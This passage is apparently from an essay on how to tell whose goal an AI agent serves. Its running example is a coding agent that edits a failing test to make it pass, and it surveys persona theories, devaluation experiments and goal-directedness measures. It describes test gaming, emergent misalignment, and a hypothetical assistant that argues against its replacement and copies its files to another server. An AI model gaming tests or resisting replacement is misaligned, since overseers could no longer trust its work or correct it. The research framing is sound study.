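- The character: the speaker or actor that the model portrays, such as a helpful assistant called Claude.
- One running instance: the model at work on a single conversation or task, together with the text that has built up there.
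- A group of instances: several copies that exchange messages or share work, as a large group of agents did in a 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face.

The answer affects what to do about the edited test. A goal that belongs to the trained model will probably turn up in every product that uses the model, while a character's goal may disappear when an operator assigns a different character. Closing the conversation should end a running instance's goal. Restarting one member of a group may not end the group's goal, because the other members can pass it back.

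A running instance of a model is hard to pick out. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that ten steps of one conversation may run in ten different data centres, and he concludes that the companion users seem to be talking to is an illusion. He compares the record of the conversation to the notes one doctor leaves for the next, which don't make the two doctors the same person, however full they are. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two copies of a model are exact functional duplicates, which two doctors never are. They also think Birch looks for the character in the wrong place, because the user and the model create it together, as two players of Dungeons & Dragons keep up a queen and a bard. They consider it real because nobody can predict the conversation well without crediting the character with a mind. That is an interpretationist standard,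 and someone who rejects it can accept their point about duplicates without accepting that the character has a mind.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world but looks like one cart to the shopper. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, calls this search for a location a dead end, but the search is useful for tracing a goal. If the coding agent has written down a plan to change the test, that plan carries over to the next command even if a different machine processes it. An investigator can delete the plan and see what the agent does.

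### Role-play and simulators

The idea that a language model plays characters is older than most of today's chatbots. In September 2022 a writer called Janus published an online essay, "Simulators", which described language models as simulators that can generate any number of characters. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) reached a similar view from the statistics of text. People with particular beliefs and desires wrote the training documents, so a model that continues a document well has to stay consistent with what the document's author, real or hypothetical, would believe and want.

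Shanahan and colleagues applied this to chatbots. A chatbot's hidden opening text works like the start of a play script. It describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues with what such a character would probably say. The training text is also full of people who fear death and fictional computers that turn on their makers, so the right cues can lead the model to play either kind of character.

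However, the model doesn't settle on a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who thinks of an object keeps it in mind until the end, but a chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits. They suggest that the chatbot's character is similarly unsettled, and that each new line of text rules out some possibilities.

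Some invented figures show how this might affect the coding agent. Suppose that, given the text so far, the model is portraying a careful engineer with probability 0.9 and a corner-cutter with probability 0.1, and that the engineer would edit a failing test 2% of the time and the corner-cutter 60%. The chance of an edit is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078, or about 8%. If the model writes an edit, the probability that it is portraying the corner-cutter rises to 0.06 ÷ 0.078, or about 0.77, and the chance of a second edit rises to about 47%. The network doesn't change between the two edits. Shanahan and colleagues offer this picture only as a way of describing what a model does, and they don't claim that the model contains a list of characters with probabilities attached.

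They go further, writing that "it is role-play all the way down". On their account, the simulator has no goals or preferences, and there is no true voice behind the characters it plays. But they were writing mainly about models fresh from pretraining, and accepted that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down after training by reward. Current coding agents have had a lot of that training, so the role-play claim needs new support before anyone applies it to the edited test.

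### How later training selects a character

Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, propose a persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

This offers an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training a model on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The same code does not have this effect when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the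 child to act rather than to bully.

On the simple explanation from reward, training that rewards the coding agent for unrequested changes to tests should strengthen that behavior. The persona selection model predicts that it should also make the Assistant more like a programmer who cheats. Such a programmer might also invent benchmark results or hide a mistake from the user, even if the training never rewarded either.

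Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. They describe a range of views:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the "operating system" view, the model only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the "router" view, a simple mechanism switches between characters in a way that serves some end, although none of the characters has that end.

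To illustrate the router, they imagine a developer who trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets a misleading answer either way, but in the second case no character has lied.

The strong shoggoth view has little evidence for it. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a model straight from pretraining would. If the network were an alien with plans of its own, we might expect some sign of them there. But a network can learn goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. Programs have learned to play superhuman Go from random starting points, and the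 CoinRun agent learned to run right without playing a character. Marks and colleagues think that much heavier training by reward could make their account less complete, though they did not notice this happening in 2025.

### The people behind a depiction

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat a sociable robot much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy, as a character with a person behind it. The paper distinguishes the raw machine, the machine seen as a depiction, and the character it depicts. In a study it discusses, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% agreed that Robovie had feelings, and 89% agreed that someone could sell it. These answers are consistent if they meant that the character had feelings and the machine could be sold.

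Clark and Fischer compare most social robots to employees who act on someone else's authority. If a bakery's server cheats a customer, the customer may blame the server but will hold the bakery responsible. A robot's designers, makers and owners are in the bakery's position, though they are harder to see than a puppeteer.

Like the tool thesis, Clark and Fischer's theory helps more with assigning responsibility than with explaining what an AI system does, because nobody chooses a coding agent's words the way a ventriloquist chooses the dummy's. The theory is also about how people interpret robots, and people could interpret a machine as a depiction whether or not it had goals of its own.

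### When role-play has real effects

Even if an AI system is only playing a role, what it does in that role has real effects that need explaining. Shanahan and colleagues, who themselves describe chatbots as role-playing, warn against taking comfort in the idea that nobody behind the role wants anything. A chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm in character, and a user who has sent it money has lost that money even if the chatbot was only acting. Clark and Fischer make the same point about a robot that plays football, whose character may be imaginary but which still kicks a real ball.

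Once a character controls tools, its goal can explain real events. Suppose an assistant playing a threatened computer emails an engineer to argue against its replacement, then copies its files to another server. An observer who knows that the character wants to survive can explain both acts and guess what it might do next. To guess well, the observer also needs to know what the character counts as survival. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that it might try to protect its hardware, every copy now running, or only the present conversation.

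A human actor has his own reasons for acting, separate from his character's. If an actor playing a thief walked off with a real necklace, we would ask what he wanted, apart from what the thief wanted. A language model may have no reasons apart from those of the character it plays. If so, we would explain its behavior by the character's goal, and then explain the character by the training and the prompt that produced it.

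The real effects show that the goal helps explain what the system does and that calling it role-play doesn't make it harmless. They don't show that the trained model has the goal, since the same network might also portray a computer that looks forward to being retired. They also don't show that the character has the goal in every sense. An interpretationist may say it does because the goal predicts the character's acts well, but the character has no body to maintain and, in Searle's view, no meaning of its own.

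### Changing the character to find the owner

Investigators can narrow down the owner by changing one thing at a time. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the reason: if a model's character is more than superficial role-play, its values and preferences should be stable across situations and over time. For the edited test, the investigator keeps the bug, the tests and the tools the same and varies three things:

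1. The prompt. Ask for "a green build" or "working code" instead of a passing test suite.
2. The character. Make the agent a patient teacher, a contractor in a hurry or a security auditor. The description shouldn't mention tests, or it will act as an instruction about them.
3. The conversation. Start afresh, start after a long run of failures, or remove an earlier edit from the record.

Each version needs many runs because the model's output is partly random. Suppose the agent edits the test in 40 of 100 runs under the original conditions. If it does so in 50 of 100 runs of another version, the difference could easily be due to chance, but if it does so in only 5, the difference almost certainly is not.

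| Result | Conclusion it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 edits in every version | The goal stays with the trained model | A fixed habit with no goal behind it, or a trait of the Assistant that leaks into other characters |
| 5 edits as the teacher, 70 as the contractor | The goal belongs to the character | The agent read the description as a hint about what the user would accept |
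| Many edits after failures or an earlier edit, few in a fresh conversation | The goal belongs to the running instance | The long conversation changed the character |
| Many edits only when several agents share the work | The goal belongs to the group | One agent copied a bad instruction to the rest |
| Almost no edits once the request changes slightly | There is no stable goal, and the wording of the request explains the edit | The new wording ruled out the edit without removing the goal |

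The third row needs particular care because *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the default character is "somewhat fragile" and can drift during certain ordinary conversations. An agent that starts editing tests after two hours may have acquired a new goal, or the model may have started portraying a different character. Running the long conversation under several characters would help distinguish these explanations.

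Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured tasks the Assistant prefers even when it was writing the user's words. In one test, they gave it a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose the Assistant's task, and cut the message off just before the result. Heads meant a maths problem about dice, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 such messages it favoured the task the Assistant prefers, while the version from before later training typically gave each result about an even chance. The model itself may have the preference, or the Assistant's traits may leak into whatever the model writes.

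*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) found that a model's preferences changed with the character it played. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model, choose between pairs of tasks, and identified a pattern in its internal activity that predicted its choices. For the default Assistant, the pattern scored harmless responses higher than harmful ones. When a prompt assigned the model an evil character, it scored harmful responses higher. Yet the same pattern influenced choices under all six other characters they tried. Those characters chose a given task about 5% or about 95% of the time, depending on the direction in which the researchers shifted the model's activity along the pattern.

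So the characters appear to share some of the mechanism behind their preferences but prefer different things. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of the single underlying set of preferences that one might expect on the shoggoth view. But their results may not hold for larger models. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, pushing the pattern had no similar effect, and the pattern did not carry over between the default Assistant and a sadistic character created by fine-tuning.

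The most likely example of a vanishing want is a goal of making paperclips. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Machines in stories about AI takeover often have this goal, and the researchers think it extremely implausible that later training encouraged it. A model that has to finish such a sentence must name some secret goal, so an investigator should check whether the goal also appears without that opening.

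If the goal behind the test-editing belongs to the Assistant, an operator may be able to reduce the editing by assigning another character, and the developer can try to train a more honest character. But nearly every customer meets the Assistant, so until someone does either, the edits could be just as common as if the goal belonged to the model.

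## Testing behaviour for a goal

An agent that edits tests under every prompt and in every character it plays may still have no goal. It may only be repeating a fixed routine, learned in training, whenever a test fails. Animal psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and know that pressing brings it, or it may press only because it has done so in that cage hundreds of times.

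In 1990 the British psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding between these explanations. An act is goal-directed if it depends on both of these:

- the subject's knowledge that the act produces the outcome
- the outcome's present value to the subject

The criteria resemble the belief and the favourable attitude that make up a reason in Davidson's account, but an experimenter can apply them to an animal that cannot answer questions. To check for the knowledge, the experimenter changes what the lever does, for instance by delivering food just as often when the rat does not press it. A rat that presses in order to get food should then press less. To check for the value, the experimenter makes the rat stop wanting the food. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes a less strict standard, by which some researchers call behaviour goal-directed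 if it changes after either alteration.

### Rats that kept pressing

In a devaluation test, experimenters make an outcome worthless to see whether the subject stops working for it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic example in 1981, using rats that had learned to press a lever for food. In the usual procedure, experimenters spoil the food by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses. They give no food during the count, because a rat that got the spoiled food for pressing could learn from that to stop.

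*Predictive representations* (2024) reports that moderately trained rats press less for a food after it has become bad. Pressing has never made these rats ill, so to press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

After long training, rats often keep pressing a lever that earned them food, even if they refuse the food when offered it. Wanting the food can't explain this pressing. The lever now triggers the movement regardless of the food's value, which psychologists call a habit. Such a rat can look more determined than one that stops, so persistence alone is poor evidence of a goal.

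Habits and goal-directed acts also seem to rely on different parts of the brain. Rats with a disrupted dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to the value of the food, while the behaviour of rats with a disrupted prefrontal cortex looks habitual.

Long training doesn't always produce a habit, at least in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe five attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining them, all of which failed. They also discuss an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes that researchers had told them were worthless. The patients knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which outcome, so they may have kept responding because of poor knowledge rather than a strong habit. An investigator who devalues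 an outcome for an AI agent should check separately that the agent knows what its action leads to.

A system can have a goal by one standard and still fail Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. Butlin would credit DQN, the Atari-playing program, with a goal because of how it learned. DQN learned to fetch a key because the key led to a door worth points. But if its engineers made the door worthless without letting it play again, it would still go for the key. It stores only a single estimate of each action's value and no record of what the action leads to, so by Heyes and Dickinson's criteria it acts from habit.

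A program could also pass a devaluation test without planning. It might store a prediction of the situations that follow each action, and combine this with what those situations are worth now. Such a program adjusts immediately if the food loses its value, but has to learn new predictions if the lever stops producing food. *Predictive representations* notes that the early experiments changed only the value of outcomes, so their results fit this simpler method as well as they fit planning. This is a good reason to also test what happens when the link between action and outcome changes.

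### Turning the criteria into tests for an agent

For the coding agent, the supposed goal is a passing test suite and the act is editing a test. Five changes would help to show what the editing depends on:

1. Make the outcome worthless.
2. Break the link between the act and the outcome.
3. Block the usual route.
4. Remove the instruction.
5. Set the supposed goal against the instruction.

It is harder to make an outcome worthless to a coding agent than to a rat. Lithium chloride changes what the food is worth to the rat itself, whereas telling the agent that nobody needs the test suite to pass any more changes what a passing suite is worth to the user. An agent that only follows orders should then stop editing, but one that wants passing tests for their own sake has no reason to stop and would keep going, just as an agent with a habit would.

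A developer would probably have to train the agent further to lower the outcome's value to the agent itself. The developer could set tasks in which the agent loses points if the test suite passes, nobody asks for a passing suite, and the agent cannot edit test files. If the agent then edits fewer tests in the original project, the editing depended on how much it valued a passing suite. The training might also change the agent in other ways, so the developer should check that its general skills and obedience are still the same.

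The investigator can run the suite from a protected copy and tell the agent that editing the visible test file has no effect, or make that file read-only. Both changes show whether the agent edits the file out of habit, because an agent that edits to make the suite pass should look for another way.

The table gives the predictions for an agent that is purely one thing or another. A real agent may be a mixture.

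| Test | Tool following orders | Habit | Own goal of passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that nobody needs the suite to pass | Stops editing | Keeps editing | Keeps editing |
| Train the agent so that a passing suite loses its value to it | Keeps editing if the user still asks for passing tests | Keeps editing | Edits less |
| Run the suite from a protected copy and tell the agent | Tries another way | Keeps editing | Tries another way |
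| Make the test file read-only | Tries another way or reports that it is stuck | Repeats the failed edit or gives up | Tries another way |
| Ask only for an explanation of the program | Explains the program | Edits if it happens to see a failing test | Looks for failing tests and makes them pass |
| Ask the agent to leave the suite failing, so that a colleague can see the bug | Leaves it failing | Edits when it sees the failing test | Makes the suite pass, unless another goal outweighs this one |

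The most informative experiment combines two of these changes. The investigator asks only for an explanation of the program and makes the test file read-only. A tool has no reason to change the tests, and a mere habit of editing them would lead to nothing further once the edit fails. An agent that still finds a way to make the suite pass, perhaps by changing which tests run, is flexibly pursuing an outcome the user did not request.

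Even then, the developer might have wanted that outcome. A company may have trained its agent to repair failing tests whenever it finds them, and the agent would then be doing what the company wanted, though no user could see that. The investigator has to check again whether the act traces back to people before calling the goal the agent's own.

Forbidding an agent to edit the test file is a weaker test than asking it for a failing test suite. If a user says "make the tests pass, but don't touch the test file" and the agent edits the file anyway, it may be following the first half of the instruction too eagerly. Researchers create a sharper conflict in experiments where following the instructions would lead to the model being shut down.

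The tests also can't distinguish every goal from obedience. An agent that wants to please the user would match the tool's column on almost every test, because pleasing people and following their orders usually require the same acts. They require different acts when the user has asked for an honest report but will dislike what it contains.

### Published tests on language models

Researchers have published very few tests of this kind on language models. Schulz and Scheuber designed a machine version of the devaluation experiment but reported no result from it. Experimenters would reward two identical copies of an agent for giving certain responses to certain cues, training one briefly and the other for a long time. They would then either set the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tell the copies that the outcome was now worthless. They would test the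 copies without feedback, as with the rats.

Schulz and Scheuber expect behaviour alone to be weak evidence, because a program can solve such a simple task in many ways. They give more weight to an experiment that silences the part of the network connecting the cue directly to the response. If the agent then becomes sensitive to the outcome's value again, an overly strong habit had caused its insensitivity. The experiment works only if the network has such a part, separate from the rest, and researchers can find it.

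The objection that models copy human text applies here, as it did to the choices between points and pain. People in that text often stop doing things that have become pointless, so a model that stops when someone calls the outcome worthless may only be continuing that pattern. To check, Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result beforehand. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read stories of trauma and fell after it read relaxation texts. They asked three outside models how a person would score, and the models predicted both changes and their size. The study therefore could not distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text.

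This problem is less serious for someone investigating an edited test, who wants to know what the editing depends on, than for Schulz and Scheuber, who want to know whether a machine shares a psychological process with people. If the agent stops editing because a sensible programmer would stop, the result is still useful to the investigator. But it doesn't show whose goal the agent was serving while it edited.

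The nearest published test of whether an outcome's value affects behaviour is Zhou and Ackerman's competition, in which models did no better work for prizes they had ranked high than for prizes they had ranked low. Widening the gap between the prizes made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than no prize at all. Calling a model "world-class" at the task in the prompt, instead of merely "skilled", did improve its work, which then won 61.2% of the comparisons. Among the stated outcomes, only harmful ones made a difference, and they led to worse work. A tool that follows instructions would behave in the same way if its developer had also trained it to avoid harm. The competition is not quite a devaluation test, because the models had never learned to work for these prizes, so there was no established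 behaviour to disrupt.

Some evidence suggests that models can at least represent which situations lead to which outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. One starting point might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a model that values starting points for where they lead should value these at 7 and 2. The models' values fitted this pattern increasingly well. But the models were only judging situations in words, and Zhou and Ackerman's results show that such judgements may not affect what a model does.

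Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested what an agent does with an object it no longer needs. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small mazes towards a goal square. In one maze a locked door blocked the way, and the agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the agent took the key 67.3% of the time.

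In most runs without a door, the agent left the key alone, so it was not simply collecting keys as Langosco and colleagues' agent did. In the remaining runs it took the key, which looks more like the behaviour of the rat at the lever. But the prompt explained the symbol for a key, and the model may have taken this as a hint that keys mattered. Running the same maze with a useless object that the prompt describes as scenery would help to rule this out.

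Published studies rarely remove the instruction either. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies usually told models to act in certain ways, so the models may only have been following instructions. The researchers instead looked for effects of a model's preferences when nobody had asked it to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice is an easy way to express a preference, but a goal that explains an edited test would have to affect how the agent does its work.

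### Pursuing a goal that someone else assigned

There is more research on how well language models pursue the goals people give them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best is therefore more goal-directed than a strong model that slacks off. They measure it like this:

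GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model is skilled enough at measuring to reach 17 cm. If it builds towers of 16 cm on average, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. A score of 1 means it makes full use of what it can do.

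To find out what each model could do, the researchers tested the necessary skills separately. In one test, the model only estimated the height of a block from measurements that varied at random, with no limit on how many it could take. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built its towers without doing so. Of the eight models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models' ranking on this measure stayed much the same across four tasks, which suggests that it reflects something fairly stable about a model. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents.

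The formula takes the goal from the prompt, so a high score is not evidence that a model has a goal of its own. A model that scores 1 for building tall towers might also score 1 for building short ones if the user asked for those, which would make it an excellent tool. Everitt and colleagues say they measure only the goal in the prompt, not any goals a model may have from its training. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses a broader notion of goal-directed behaviour, which includes forming objectives as well as understanding and achieving them. The block-building tasks don't test whether a model forms objectives.

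A low score may be more revealing, because a model that can measure accurately but doesn't make the effort might be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and they compare such a model to an animal that saves energy while it works for food. If the developer wanted short answers, though, the competing goal still comes from people.

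One of their experiments comes close to devaluing an outcome. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". It did better after the encouragement and worse after the discouragement, especially with five blocks. This looks like sensitivity to what the outcome is worth, but "why bother" also suggests making less effort, and a tool that follows hints would do so. A cleaner version would tell the model that nobody will use the tower and leave out any comment on how hard to try.

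### A scale of functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. They want regulators and companies to supervise a system more closely the more it does so. Their protocol, FIT-Eval, scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- Purpose: it keeps to a stable objective despite distractions.
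- Foresight: it anticipates what its actions will lead to.
- Volition: it starts tasks and chooses actions without waiting for a prompt.
- Temporal commitment: it keeps up a plan over time and after interruptions.
- Coherence: its steps fit its objective, and its explanations fit its steps.

The average of the five scores determines an "intentionality level". An average below 1 gives level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari describe an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts, suggests negotiating positions and revises clauses unasked. They estimate its average at 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and recommend that a lawyer approve its important clauses.

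The scale does not measure whose goal the system is pursuing. A system can score highly for purpose by repeatedly returning to an objective that the user specified. Suppose an agent scores 0 for volition, because it never acts without a prompt, and 4 on everything else. Its average is 16 ÷ 5, or 3.2, so a completely obedient tool reaches the second-highest level. Volition comes closest to measuring whether the goal is the system's own, but an agent can earn points for it by starting subtasks that serve its user's request.

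FIT-Eval also has no devaluation test. A routine that survives interruptions could score points for temporal commitment even if it would continue after its outcome became worthless. Because the protocol uses only behaviour, outside auditors, who seldom have access to a model's internals, can use it, but it can't show what inside the system produced the score.

These gaps matter less for deciding how much supervision a system needs, because an obedient agent that can carry out long plans is dangerous in the wrong hands, wherever its goals come from. Chiappetta and Mahari describe FIT-Eval as an unvalidated proposal and warn that systems might display the right behaviour only during an evaluation. Someone investigating an edited test could use the separate scores to describe the agent, but the overall level would not help explain the edit.

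### Warnings from research on ape language

In the 1970s, several teams taught sign language to apes and reported that the animals were using it much as people do. The American psychologist Herbert Terrace ran one of these projects with a chimpanzee called Nim. When he studied video recordings, he found that much of Nim's signing imitated what the teachers had just signed. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), argue that research on scheming AI risks similar mistakes, including reliance on anecdotes, missing controls and leading descriptions.

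A single transcript in which a coding agent falsifies a test means little without the number of runs in which it repaired the code. Without a control, such as the same project with no request to pass the tests, the investigator can't tell whether the agent was following the request. Writing that the agent "cheated to protect its score" assumes the goal that the investigation is supposed to establish, whereas "the agent changed the expected value from 4 to 5" leaves the explanation open.

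Questions can be leading too. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study of AI wellbeing by Ren and colleagues, who placed transcripts of two conversations in a model's context as if it had taken part in them. They asked the model, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" and told it to answer only A or B. A model that follows the instruction cannot reply that neither did. Williams argues that existing experiments of this kind don't adequately separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements and role-play.

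One could reply to Summerfield and colleagues that controlled studies now exist. Zhou and Ackerman's competition had blind judges and paired prompts that differed only in the promised outcome. Arghal and colleagues compared mazes that differed only in a key or a door. Summerfield himself helped lead the study by Slama and colleagues.

The reply is right that researchers can run such studies, but the studies don't support the bolder claims about what AI systems want. Zhou and Ackerman's main result was negative, though they did not test the most advanced models available. Slama and colleagues' results were mixed, and Everitt and colleagues examined only assigned goals.

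Controls can also fail to rule out the most important alternative explanation. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. Most compared the machine with an identical copy that had not had the same experience, a better control than ape researchers could use. But no study of a model trained on text had ruled out that the model was extrapolating from that text. In 13 of the 43, the study's own data fit some other explanation better than a process shared with people. In 12 of those, a description, an instruction or a change in the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. Language models coded the studies, but two models from different developers agreed on the classification of 41 of the 43. The audit was not about goals, but if researchers tell a model what it is supposed to want, their study has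 the same weakness.

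## Calculating how well a goal explains behaviour

Experiments seldom settle whether an agent edits tests to pursue a goal or out of habit, so an investigator has to judge which explanation fits the evidence better. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and their collaborators have proposed four ways to calculate this. The methods suit small artificial worlds much better than whole software projects, but small cases are enough to show what kind of evidence favours a goal and how much the answer depends on who does the calculation.

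### Goals against fixed rules

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's choice between stances into a calculation that compares two ways of describing a system. A "device" responds to what it observes by following a fixed rule, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An "agent" does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes.

The calculation needs a record of what the system observed and did, a list of possible rules and a list of possible goals. As in Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralisation, the observer averages the probability of the recorded moves over all the goals (G) and over all the rules (D), with more weight on those that seem likelier beforehand. For an observer who starts out undecided, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

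P(agent) = G ÷ (G + D)

Suppose a system that can move in four directions starts at the left end of a narrow passage. Under one description, it seeks a goal at the right end, making its best move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.033. Under the other, it follows the rule "always go right", with the same rate of mistakes. While the passage is straight, both descriptions give every move to the right a probability of 0.9, so even a hundred such moves don't change the odds between them.

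Further along, the passage bends upwards for three squares to get round an obstacle, and the system goes up. Each upward move has a probability of 0.9 for the goal-seeker, because up is now the best move, but only 0.033 under the rule, where it is a mistake. Each of the three moves therefore favours the goal-seeker by 27 to 1, and together they favour it by 27 × 27 × 27, or 19,683 to 1.

The goal-seeker's advantage of 19,683 to 1 is so large because its only competitor was a very weak rule. Suppose the observer adds a second rule, "go right, but go up if there is a wall to the right", which predicts the detour as well as the goal does. If the two rules have equal weight, D is about half of G, and the advantage shrinks to about 2 to 1. If the observer thinks the wall rule is far-fetched and gives it only 1% of the weight, the advantage is about 100 to 1.

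Adding goals has the opposite effect. If the observer considers four equally likely destinations and three of them predict the path badly, G falls to about a quarter of its previous value. The two equally weighted rules then beat the four goals by about 2 to 1, although the system's behaviour has not changed.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the calculation favoured a device by more than ten million to one. A simple reaction explained the turns at walls better than a desire to avoid walls, which an observer might have attributed to the triangle. The calculation still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away,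 so competence was not essential.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation classified the triangle as a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but as an agent if they could occasionally change goals.

The method can also give a confident answer when neither description fits. It gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device. The calculation allows only agents and devices, so evidence against one always counts in favour of the other.

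Another difficulty is that a fixed rule can be complicated enough to predict everything that the goal predicts. For example, the rule could be a long program that works out the quickest route to the balloon and takes it. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest halving a description's weight for each extra bit of length, and perhaps also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. By this standard a thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a much clearer case for explaining behaviour by a goal. It played well even without looking ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" takes one line, whereas a description of it as a device would be mostly a huge list of numbers.

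A coding agent is more like AlphaGo in this respect. But investigators can't list all the rules it might be following, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. The lesson of the detour still applies. A hundred projects where editing the test file works are like the straight passage, and a project where it doesn't is like the bend.

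### Changing what actions do

A record shows only what a system did, and a system can do the right thing by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No other rock would reduce the flow of water better, but this one would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the way they choose what to do) if their actions influenced the world differently.

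To apply this definition, an investigator needs a list of variables, such as the system's action and its outcome, and must be able to change how each variable depends on the others. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

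If the investigator moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the move should start choosing left. It should do the same if the cheese stays put but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips. If the mouse adapts in these ways, the investigator can conclude that its choice depends on where the choice leads.

Further changes can separate ends from means. Suppose the investigator arranges for the mouse to get cheese just as often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that applies this test to every pair of variables and produces a diagram marking which are decisions and which are outcomes that the system values for their own sake.

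The proof that the diagram is correct holds only under demanding assumptions, including that the system makes the best possible choice in every situation after every change. The system must also have information about each change, perhaps from many repeated trials. Few real systems are this capable, and when the assumptions fail, the procedure can identify agents that aren't there.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what the investigator includes in it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But engineers who knew about the cooler would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same is true of most game-playing programs, because their policies no longer change after training. Kenton and colleagues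 regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

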